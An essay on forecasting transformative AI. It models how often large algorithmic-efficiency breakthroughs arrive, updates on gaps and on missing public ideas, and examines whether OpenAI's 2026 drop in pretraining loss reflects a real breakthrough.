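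Karnofsky's limits for 2060 and 2100 can't be proven wrong yet. The forecast's main error is a date that now looks too late, which doesn't contradict an upper limit on the date, though a limit that turns out to be decades too late isn't much help with planning. His ceiling of 50% for 2036 looks weaker now. Alexander describes current estimates as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so many informed people would now put the probability above 50%.

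A forecaster can put both positions into numbers by estimating how often large efficiency gains arrive, how likely current methods are to be enough, and how soon someone might find a missing idea.

### Efficiency breakthroughs as random jumps

Amodei says that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that act as multipliers on compute. Many are small (about 1.2×), some are medium-sized (about 2×), and occasionally one is very large (about 10×).

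Multipliers add on a log scale, so the total gain in OOM is a sum of jumps:

log gain = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N

Each D is the size of one jump. Both the sizes and the number of jumps, N, are random. In the simplest version, jumps of each class arrive independently at a constant average frequency. If class k arrives f_k times per year and each jump is worth d_k OOM, then over t years:

mean = t × (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃)

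variance = t × (f₁d₁² + f₂d₂² + f₃d₃²)

The variance measures how far the total is likely to be from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The variance depends on the square of each jump's size, so rare large jumps add much more to the uncertainty than to the average.

Amodei gives sizes but no frequencies, so the frequencies here are invented.

| Size of jump | OOM | Times per year | OOM per year | Share of mean | Share of variance |
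|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 0.079 | 3 | 0.24 | 49% | 11% |
| 2× | 0.301 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 31% | 28% |
| 10× | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 20% | 61% |

The mean gain is 0.49 OOM per year, or about 3×, close to the rate implied by an 8-month halving time. From 2026 to 2050 the mean gain totals 11.7 OOM, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Breakthroughs in the 10× class account for a fifth of that mean and about three-fifths of the variance. An average of 2.4 of them occur by 2050, with a 9% chance of none and a 10% chance of five or more.

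Luck matters less over long periods. The standard deviation is 83% of the mean for a single year, 26% for ten years and 17% for 24 years. A forecaster can therefore rely mostly on a steady rate when forecasting to 2050, but not when forecasting to 2028.

The mix of jump sizes matters even if the average rate doesn't change. In the next table, jumps of only one size produce the full 4× yearly gain that Amodei guessed.

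| Only jumps of this size | Times per year | Mean gain by 2050 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 7.6 | 14.4 OOM | 1.1 OOM |
| 2× | 2 | 14.4 OOM | 2.1 OOM |
| 10× | 0.6 | 14.4 OOM | 3.8 OOM |

The gain from the largest class of breakthroughs is the hardest to estimate. Josephson estimates the Transformer's gain at 10–50× at large scale. If each breakthrough in the largest class in the first example gave a 50× gain instead of 10×, at the same frequency, the mean gain by 2050 would rise to 13.4 OOM and the standard deviation to 2.9.

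The frequency of breakthroughs is an even bigger problem. Suppose researchers have seen one 10× jump in ten years. The natural estimate is 0.1 per year, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.56. Over 24 years, 10× jumps alone could therefore add anywhere from almost nothing to 13 OOM.

So the standard deviation of 2.0 OOM understates the uncertainty, because it measures only the chance variation that remains when the frequencies are known exactly. If all three frequencies could equally well be 50% higher or 50% lower, the standard deviation rises to about 6 OOM. A simulation that uses one fixed set of frequencies will produce too narrow a range of outcomes, however many random histories it draws. It should draw new frequencies for each history.

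Two other simplifications raise the total. Amodei's multipliers include ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips, which don't belong in A. The sum also assumes that separate gains multiply in full, but they did not in the ablation experiments. The total cannot exceed the ceiling, however many jumps are added.

### Avoiding double counting

A measured trend may already include the gains from past breakthroughs, so adding a separate allowance for breakthroughs can count those gains twice. With an allowance of one extra 10× breakthrough every ten years, double counting would overstate efficiency in 2050 by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

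It is safer to remove the large jumps from the record first. Suppose efficiency rose by 4.9 OOM in ten years, and one 10× jump contributed 1 OOM of that. The remaining 3.9 OOM gives a background rate of 0.39 OOM per year. The forecaster can project that rate and add random 10× jumps at an average of one per decade. The mean is still the historical 0.49 OOM per year, but the forecast now includes the uncertainty about when the large jumps will come.

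Someone who expects 10× jumps to become twice as common, at 0.2 per year, can legitimately add 2.4 OOM by 2050.

An allowance also makes sense if the record happens to contain no large jumps. If large jumps occur at a true frequency of 0.1 per year, a ten-year record has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the measured trend would be too low. It has a 26% chance of containing two or more, in which case the trend would be too high. A forecaster therefore has to check how many large jumps the record contains before deciding whether to add an allowance.

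### Breakthroughs that make a task feasible

Alexander illustrates the other kind of breakthrough in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his earlier summary of the dispute. He imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth in the size of ships until one is as big as the moon, and so predicts space travel in 2052. Bigger ships don't help, because space travel requires a rocket.

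The simplest model for this has two inputs. One is w, the probability that current methods would be enough, given sufficient compute and ordinary improvements. The other is p, the chance per year that someone finds the missing idea if they aren't. After t years:

probability that a workable method exists = w + (1 − w) × (1 − (1 − p)^t)

The next table gives the result for 2050, with t equal to 24.

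| Weight on current methods (w) | p = 1% per year | p = 2% per year | p = 5% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 57% | 80% |
| 60% | 69% | 75% | 88% |
| 90% | 92% | 94% | 97% |

The yearly chance of a breakthrough matters a great deal to someone sceptical of current methods but hardly at all to someone confident in them. Breakthroughs had little influence on Cotra's forecast because she in effect put 90% weight on current methods.

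Once a workable method exists, developers still need time to turn it into a product and enough money for the training run. Suppose w is 60%, p is 2%, a new idea takes five years to develop, and there is an 80% chance that either kind of system is affordable by 2050. Current methods contribute 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. A new idea has to arrive within 19 years to be developed by 2050. The probability of that is 32%, so new ideas contribute 0.4 × 0.32 × 0.8, or about 10%. The total is 58%, compared with 75% in the table.

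This version still leaves out Yudkowsky's main point, that a new method can arrive first even if the old one would have worked eventually. Suppose current methods have a 30% chance of producing transformative AI by 2040, and each year there is a separate 2% chance that someone finds a method that needs much less compute and can be used immediately. The chance of finding such a method within 14 years is 25%, so the combined probability is 1 − 0.70 × 0.75, or about 47%. If slow progress with current methods makes people search harder and raises the yearly chance to 5%, the combined probability is 66%.

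In these terms, Karnofsky had a fairly high w and a low p for the first 15 years. Yudkowsky had a low w and a p that was high over decades but impossible to time. Neither w nor p comes from a measured trend, and faster efficiency gains don't directly change either.

The same research can count as either kind of breakthrough, depending on the performance target. Alexander quotes Paul Christiano's comparison of a modern chess program with Fritz, which won the computer championship in 1995. After 20 years of research, algorithms could have won that championship with about 50 times (1.7 OOM) less compute. But to reach the standard of 2015, Christiano says, "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up", so reaching it required the new research.

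Mark Xu, another participant in the discussion, has a plausible explanation. Each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, and beyond it the returns fall steeply. New algorithms are somewhat more efficient within the old range, but their main benefit is extending it. Researchers tend to find a suitable algorithm soon after they have the compute to use it, so progress looks smooth from outside.

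If Xu is right, a forecaster can include changes of method in a steady trend. Vanessa Kosoy, whose objection he was answering, was suspicious of one assumption, that the relation between compute and performance stays smooth across very different algorithms. It has stayed fairly smooth since 2020, but almost all progress in that time came from one family of methods, so this is weak evidence that it would stay smooth after a switch to another.

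### Large jumps in the history of technology

The yearly chance of a very large jump is hard to estimate from AI alone, so it helps to look at other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building height to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, so it came 95 years early. They counted a jump as large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and as robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

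Ten events produced large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
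- a superconductor discovered in 1987

About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a jump each year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of total progress. At 0.1% per year, the chance of a jump in a given trend between 2026 and 2050 is 2.4%.

That figure is best read as a loose upper limit, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Other problems may make it too low. The researchers studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Several records also include thousands of years with poor data, which lowers the yearly frequency. Grace expects errors in the details, but would be surprised if better work on the ten events added or removed more than three.

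The more serious problem with using this as a base rate for AI is that a jump is judged large or small relative to the progress before it, and most of these technologies had been improving very slowly. The last column of the next table shows how far ahead of schedule the same multiple would put algorithmic efficiency if it normally gains 0.49 OOM per year.

| Event | Multiple of previous record | Years ahead of its own trend | Years ahead at 0.49 OOM per year |
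|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 superconductor | about 3× | 140 | 1.0 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | about 4× | about 350 | 1.2 |
| Great Eastern, by weight | about 5× | about 400 | 1.4 |
| First intercontinental missile | about 35× | about 500 | 3.2 |
| Nuclear weapons, energy for their weight | about 2,000× | about 7,000 | 7 |

Even a jump the size of the one from chemical explosives to nuclear weapons would put AI only about seven years ahead of trend. An algorithmic breakthrough would have to save 49 OOM at once to count as large by AI Impacts' definition, which is more than any plausible ceiling allows. The 0.1% frequency therefore doesn't mean that Amodei's very large multipliers are rare, and it can't be used as the yearly chance of finding a missing idea.

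How early a breakthrough appears also depends on the trend it is compared with. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the faster-than-exponential trend that British warships followed.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved very smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, which many people would name as the breakthrough of the past 15 years, was only a few years ahead of earlier results in its competition. Those results went back just two years, however. Two trends are also too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

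Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft got faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were several times faster than ships. Grace thinks someone tracking the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the jump from missiles. Something can become feasible without a new idea, so a forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of a jump may be ignoring useful information about how close the threshold is.

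The study also points to a weakness in the random-jump model, which treats each jump as a one-off. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose 5.7 degrees per year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

If AI behaves the same way, the change in rate could matter much more than the jump. For example, if a 10× breakthrough in 2034 also doubled the background rate of 0.39 OOM per year, the jump would add 1 OOM by 2050 and the faster progress would add about 6 more.

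## What a lack of breakthrough ideas should change in a forecast

The random-jump model needs a frequency for large breakthroughs, and forecasters who see none on the way may want to lower it. But people who say that AI lacks breakthrough ideas can mean several things:

- Nobody has publicly proposed an idea that looks likely to produce a large advance.
- There hasn't been a large advance for some time.
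- Current methods can't produce transformative AI, however much compute they get, unless someone has a new idea.

None of these claims implies the others. A shortage of published ideas mainly affects the forecast for the next few years. A long gap since the last large advance lowers the estimated rate of such advances, which affects the whole forecast to 2050. If transformative AI requires a new idea, its date can move by decades, even though the efficiency gain may hardly change.

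### When no promising idea is public

Palazzolo, in *Why Some Researchers at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon Want to Change*, finds that almost every AI researcher seems to have several candidate ideas for breakthroughs. Some want models that keep learning after their initial training, and others want to rework the training process. Researchers don't agree on which ideas will work, and past cases suggest that agreement comes late.

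The Transformer was published in a 2017 paper about translation, when the size of its benefit was not yet known. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a roughly 350-fold saving over LSTMs, but for training runs far larger than those of any language model in 2017. Someone who read the Transformer paper that year could still have badly underestimated the benefit.

The broader recipe for language models is older still. In a talk that xiyuanyang-code transcribed in *Pre training Is Dead*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever showed slides from ten years earlier that described training a large neural network on a large dataset to predict text.

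With reasoning models, secrecy mattered more. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results in mid-2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, more than a year later. It hid the model's chain of thought, mainly so that nobody would train the model to make its reasoning look good, but also to stop competitors from distilling it. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning were already well known, but outsiders couldn't see that OpenAI had made them work together.

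Companies also rarely share their measurements, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores for the first time in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors.

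Bayes' theorem shows how much a forecaster should infer from the lack of a promising public idea. Suppose the chance of a large breakthrough in the next five years is initially 30%. If one is coming, there is a 40% chance that outsiders can already identify the idea behind it. If none is coming, there is a 20% chance that they pick out an idea anyway, because some promising ideas fail. Seeing no such idea is then 60% likely if a breakthrough is coming and 80% likely if not, so the chance of a breakthrough becomes:

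(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 24%

These inputs are invented, but the result depends mostly on what share of breakthroughs outsiders can identify in advance. If they could identify 90%, the chance of a breakthrough would fall to 5%. The Transformer and reasoning models suggest that the share is closer to 40%.

Lowering the chance of a breakthrough from 30% to 24% removes less than 0.1 expected breakthroughs. If each breakthrough is worth 10×, this lowers the forecast for 2050 by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude. The literature of 2026 is even weaker evidence about the 2040s, because breakthroughs in that decade could come from ideas nobody has had yet.

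A shortage of ideas can also end quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a talk that the company was first short of research ideas, then of compute and then of good data (summarised by Wallstreetcn in *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*). He said compute was still the main constraint, but that research had again produced major breakthroughs in the previous six months.

### Pachocki's expectation for 2027

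Pachocki argues that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027*. He reasons that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so AI systems that do research could quickly find many of them.

His precedent is mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread.

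Both parts of the argument have some support. The Chinchilla correction was a simple change to the balance between parameters and data, yet it came two years after the Kaplan rule. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that one OpenAI researcher traced a key insight behind GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining to discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Another said an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents also completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

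But mathematics may be an unusually favourable precedent, because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while testing a new training method may take a large training run. Pachocki wrote in September that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute, so automated researchers could have more ideas than they have the compute to test. OpenAI also attributes the recent acceleration in its pretraining mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

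Pachocki can see unpublished results, so his view deserves more weight than an outsider's impression that nothing is coming. But he says only that an avalanche could happen, and gives no probability. A forecaster might allow a 30% chance that, from 2027, 10× advances arrive at 0.3 per year instead of 0.1. That would add 0.3 × 0.2 × 23, or about 1.4 OOM, to the expected gain by 2050. The addition should be smaller if the avalanche mostly brings forward ideas that people would have found later anyway.

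### When no large advance has come for some time

A gap in the record is evidence about the frequency of breakthroughs, f. Because f is unknown, a forecaster needs a probability distribution for it. A convenient choice is the Gamma distribution, which has two settings, a shape a and a number of years b. Its average is a/b breakthroughs per year. With this distribution:

chance of at least one breakthrough in t years = 1 − (b / (b + t))^a

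After seeing n breakthroughs in y years, the forecaster adds n to a and y to b.

Suppose the initial estimate is one breakthrough per ten years, with a = 1 and b = 10. The chance of at least one in the 24 years to 2050 is 1 − 10/34, or 71%. If f were known to be 0.1 per year, the chance would be 91%. The first figure is lower because breakthroughs may be much rarer than the average estimate.

Suppose nine years pass without a breakthrough. The shape stays at 1 and b rises to 19, so the estimated frequency falls to 0.053 breakthroughs per year. The chance of at least one breakthrough in the next 24 years falls to 1 − 19/43, or 56%, and the expected number falls from 2.4 to 1.3.

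The forecast should change less when more evidence lies behind the initial estimate. A shape of 1 with 10 years carries about as much weight as seeing one breakthrough in a decade. A forecaster who had seen five in 50 years would start from the same average of 0.1 per year, but nine years without a breakthrough would lower the chance only from 86% to 82%.

Delays in recognising breakthroughs also weaken the evidence. If outsiders take three years to recognise a breakthrough, nine years without a recognised one give only six years of reliable evidence, so the chance falls to 60% instead of 56%.

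*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that if a piece of evidence would raise a forecast, its absence should lower the forecast by the same amount. Its absence should lower the forecast, but the amounts are equal only when the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing. For example, if the initial estimate is 0.1 breakthroughs per year, a year without a breakthrough lowers it to 0.091, while a year with one raises it to 0.182. Years without a breakthrough are common even when breakthroughs are fairly frequent, so each such year should lower the forecast only slightly.

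### Whether the years since 2017 were quiet

The nine-year example fits AI only if nothing since the Transformer counts as a 10× advance. That view is reasonable for pretraining. Most leading language models are still Transformers, and the largest later change that Gundlach and colleagues identified, the Chinchilla correction, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale.

OpenAI's figures show a long lull too. TheZvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining performance hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that companies had spent a year releasing strong smaller models but no dramatically better large ones.

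The lull was real, at least at OpenAI, but it did not predict what came next. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and about 0.156 per year after that. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the change in slope comes from how OpenAI measured its models. TheZvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used little test data. Raschka (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026) takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining is still improving.

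Benchmarks give a different picture of the same years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, the 22-point difference equals about 30 times as much effective compute.

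Better algorithms explain only part of that, because developers also used more compute for reinforcement learning and for running the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on most of its measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but that several changes happened within the same few months. One measure, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Still, given Anson Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks, there is a good case for counting reasoning models as one large advance.

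The next table uses the same initial estimate and varies only the number of 10× advances since 2017. The expected gain includes the smaller jumps from the random-jump model and assumes no ceiling.

| 10× advances in nine years | Estimated frequency | Chance of another by 2050 | Expected gain by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 per year | 56% | 10.6 OOM |
| 1 | 0.11 per year | 80% | 11.8 OOM |
| 2 | 0.16 per year | 91% | 13.1 OOM |

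Counting one advance instead of none raises the expected gain by 1.3 orders of magnitude, so how a forecaster classifies reasoning models matters more than the absence of a promising public idea. The count should use the same measure as the forecast. A count of zero is defensible for pretraining loss up to 2025, but one is more reasonable for a forecast based on benchmarks.

### When current methods can't succeed without a new idea

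We can't infer the probability that current methods are enough, w in the earlier model, from the number of recent breakthroughs. Yudkowsky doubted that scaling up the GPT design would be enough. The large gap between how humans and machines learn shows that better methods may exist, but not that they are necessary.

Some insiders, including OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, think that researchers already have what they need. Recent results also make it harder to argue that current methods can't produce original work. Huxiu reports that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof is strong evidence about reasoning, but weaker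 evidence about work where feedback is slow or where a model has to learn on the job.

A well-known pessimistic estimate, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), treats the missing algorithms as one of many obstacles. It considers whether AI will do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. It divides the question into ten steps and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

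| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't stop progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't stop progress | 90% |
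| Severe depressions don't stop progress | 95% |

The estimated probabilities for all the steps multiply to 0.4%. The 60% estimate reflects that nobody knew how to build such a system, although progress was promising and effort was growing. But this step has little effect on the conclusion. Raising it to 100% increases the product to 0.7%, and raising the learning step to 100% as well increases it to 1.7%. Most of the pessimism comes from the estimates for hardware, robots and politics.

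Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They say the method would be unfair if they had overlooked other routes to the goal or failed to make each probability properly conditional on the earlier steps, but they believe they avoided both mistakes. For example, they assumed that a world with the right algorithms would build chip factories much faster than today's world, but would also face more risk of war and regulation.

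Proper conditioning is hard, though, because the technical steps have common causes. Algorithms good enough for the first step could also help to design robots, cut running costs and reduce the number of chips required. Moderate errors in the same direction compound quickly. If such algorithms raise the probabilities of the learning, cost, robot and production steps to 70%, 40%, 80% and 70%, and everything else is unchanged, the product becomes 3.5%, about nine times the original estimate.

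Using separate thresholds can also miss cases where one improvement makes up for another. Suppose software and hardware must together cut costs by 4 OOM, and each is equally likely to contribute 1, 2 or 3 OOM. The chance that both contribute at least 2 OOM is 44%, but the chance that the total reaches 4 OOM is 67%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this problem within their cost step by combining probability distributions for software and hardware, but it is harder to avoid between steps. For instance, an AI that learns slowly could still acquire skills quickly if thousands of copies practised at once and pooled what they learned.

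"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" also uses a definition of transformative AI that requires some steps other definitions don't. AI that automated research and office work could change the world before cheap robots existed. So the paper's 0.4% estimate shouldn't replace an estimate of whether someone will find a missing idea.

The 60% is more useful for that purpose. If the yearly chance is constant over the 20 years to 2043, it is about 4.5%. At that rate, someone who thought in 2026 that the algorithms were still missing would give researchers a 67% chance of finding them by 2050.

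### The effect on the gain and on the date

In the random-jump model, the expected gain by 2050 is 11.7 OOM. Removing every 10× advance lowers it to 9.3 OOM. Progress at the slower rate would reach 11.7 OOM in about 2056, six years later. If the ceiling is 5 OOM, both figures exceed it, so removing the large advances makes almost no difference to the total by 2050.

Even the reduction of 2.4 OOM applies only if large jumps contributed to the measured trend. If efficiency rose by 0.49 OOM per year for nine years without a single 10× advance, smaller improvements produced all of that gain, and a forecaster has no reason to subtract 0.1 OOM per year for missing breakthroughs.

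A lack of breakthroughs changes the forecast date little if current methods are enough. For example, a system might need 10 OOM more effective compute than developers had in 2026. If training compute grows by 0.24 OOM per year, as in the earlier biological anchors example, effective compute would reach that target in about 2040 with occasional 10× advances and in about 2042 without them.

If a new idea is necessary, effective compute alone does not determine the date. The next table assumes a constant yearly chance of finding the idea, five more years to develop it, and enough compute by then.

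| Yearly chance of finding the idea | Median year it is found | Median year the system works | Chance it works by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2095 | 2100 | 17% |
| 2% | 2060 | 2065 | 32% |
| 5% | 2040 | 2045 | 62% |
| 10% | 2033 | 2038 | 86% |

If the missing idea has a 2% chance of being found each year, the median date is 2065, compared with about 2040 if current methods are enough. A 10% yearly chance gives a median of 2038, slightly earlier than 2040 because the example assumes that enough compute is already available when the idea is ready. If the new method also needed 10 orders of magnitude more effective compute, the system couldn't work before about 2040, however soon someone found the idea.

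Few forecasters are certain that a new idea is necessary, so w usually lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with a 2% yearly chance of finding the idea, a w of 60% gave a 58% probability of transformative AI by 2050. That probability falls to 42% if w is 30%, and to about 26% if w is zero. A shortage of published ideas may justify a slightly lower yearly chance for the next few years. But it doesn't show that current methods will fail, so it isn't a reason to lower w.

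## Telling a breakthrough from other causes of a jump

Forecasters can overreact to a burst of progress as easily as to a lull. Several causes more ordinary than a breakthrough can produce the same jump on a graph, and most of them would add little or nothing to a forecast for 2050. The best benchmark scores started to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, and OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. Treating either change as a new rate of algorithmic progress and extending it to 2050 could add more than ten orders of magnitude (OOM) to the forecast.

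### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with causes that leave algorithmic efficiency unchanged, and to count as a breakthrough only what they can't explain:

1. Check the measure. Score all the models again on the same text, in a unit that doesn't depend on how each model splits text into tokens, and repeat this with other kinds of text.
2. Check the training compute. Plot performance against FLOP instead of dates. If the new models lie on the old curve, the company only trained bigger models.
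3. Check for delayed release. Find out when researchers developed each method, which may be long before a product used it.
4. Check the training stage. Compare models before and after post-training, with the same limit on how much text they can produce for each answer.
5. See what later models do. After a one-off advance, progress returns to its old rate from a higher level. If the rate itself has risen, the gap above the old trend keeps growing.

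Suppose a company releases a model whose loss would have taken 100 times the compute of its previous model to reach with the old methods. The company used only 20 times as much compute, so its algorithms became five times as efficient. If this gain came from two years of research that had not yet been used in a large model, efficiency improved by 2.2× per year. A large jump at release can therefore come from slower progress than the 3× per year implied by an 8-month halving time.

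The second check needs a chart that few companies publish, but *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a company building AI coding agents, includes one. Magic measured loss in bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. Its model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with 48× less training compute on private code, 45× less on research papers and 127× less on mathematics. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the savings were 47×, 35× and 15×, respectively. So even in a careful comparison, the measured gain depends on the text and the rival model.

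The chart should also show the old methods at the new scale. Otherwise, when a company's training runs grew, a scale-dependent method it had known for years could look like a new discovery. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data that would reveal such effects.

### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. In Raschka's example, a model sees "I really like" and assigns a probability to the next word, "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens in the test. A value of 0.90 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

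Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to these figures for METR. The first falls by 0.022 per year before February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit. The ratio is between 4 and 10 depending on how METR fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

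The ratio compares the slopes of a loss curve, so it doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. OpenAI's loss had hardly moved for three years, so even ordinary progress would look fast by comparison. The new slope also can't last. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 per year from 0.76, it would reach zero within five years, which would require a model that predicts every token of unseen code with certainty.

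### Whether the measure changed

TheZvi worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o used the newer o200k, which has about twice as many possible tokens. A larger vocabulary usually makes tokens longer, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If o200k put 5% more text in each token, a model that would have scored 0.86 with the old tokenizer would score about 0.90 with the new one.

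An uncorrected tokenizer switch could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early slope too flat. It can't explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI switched again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

Toby Ord raises a stronger objection to the measurements. OpenAI tested its models on code, and companies have been training recent models with more focus on code, so loss on code could fall quickly while loss on other text fell slowly. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that can still improve pretraining. A faster fall in loss on code would be a real gain for programming, but a forecaster shouldn't assume the same gain for every ability.

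Patel and Han avoided this problem in the September 2026 experiment that separated data from model design (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). They trained their models on different datasets, so they compared benchmark scores instead of loss on a fixed text. OpenAI's 13 models surely differ in their training data too.

Some evidence counts against Ord's explanation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, using only text newer than any of the models' training data. The three measures agreed closely, and his results hardly depended on which one he used. However, each measure averaged three datasets. Individual datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI used a single small one. OpenAI could easily settle the question by repeating the test on web text and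 scientific papers.

### Compute and two years of research

OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of its models, and Raschka says he would still like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of a jump came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

Size alone can lower this loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model OpenAI released in early 2025, reached about 0.876, compared with about 0.90 for GPT-4o. TheZvi notes that GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So part of the recent fall only brought OpenAI's main models to a level it had already reached with a larger model.

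In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks ordinary research and a delayed scale-up can explain most of the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had built up, and then used the compute it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. The timing fits this account, since about five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months.

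gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's report for leaving it out. OpenAI's own announcement gives it some support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as bringing together "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. The newsletter Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate" model, after the company's data-centre programme, and also "lightly looped", which suggests a design that passes data through some layers more than once. If so, compute and methods changed together.

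A rough calculation suggests that the null hypothesis of ordinary growth could explain the fall in log-perplexity between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and the strongest model in OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.90 to 0.76, or by 16%. On Magic's private code, each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about 10% at first, then 9%, then 4%. If OpenAI's models followed a similar curve, a 16% fall would take between 1.7 and 4.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Ordinary growth over the two and a half years between the two models, at 3× per year for algorithms and 5× per year for training compute, would add 2.9 orders of magnitude, which is within that range.

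So the fall could have happened without a breakthrough, though one remains possible. If the flattest part of Magic's curve is the best guide, more than one order of magnitude of the fall remains unexplained. OpenAI's models are much larger than Magic's and trained differently, so only OpenAI's own scaling curves could narrow the range.

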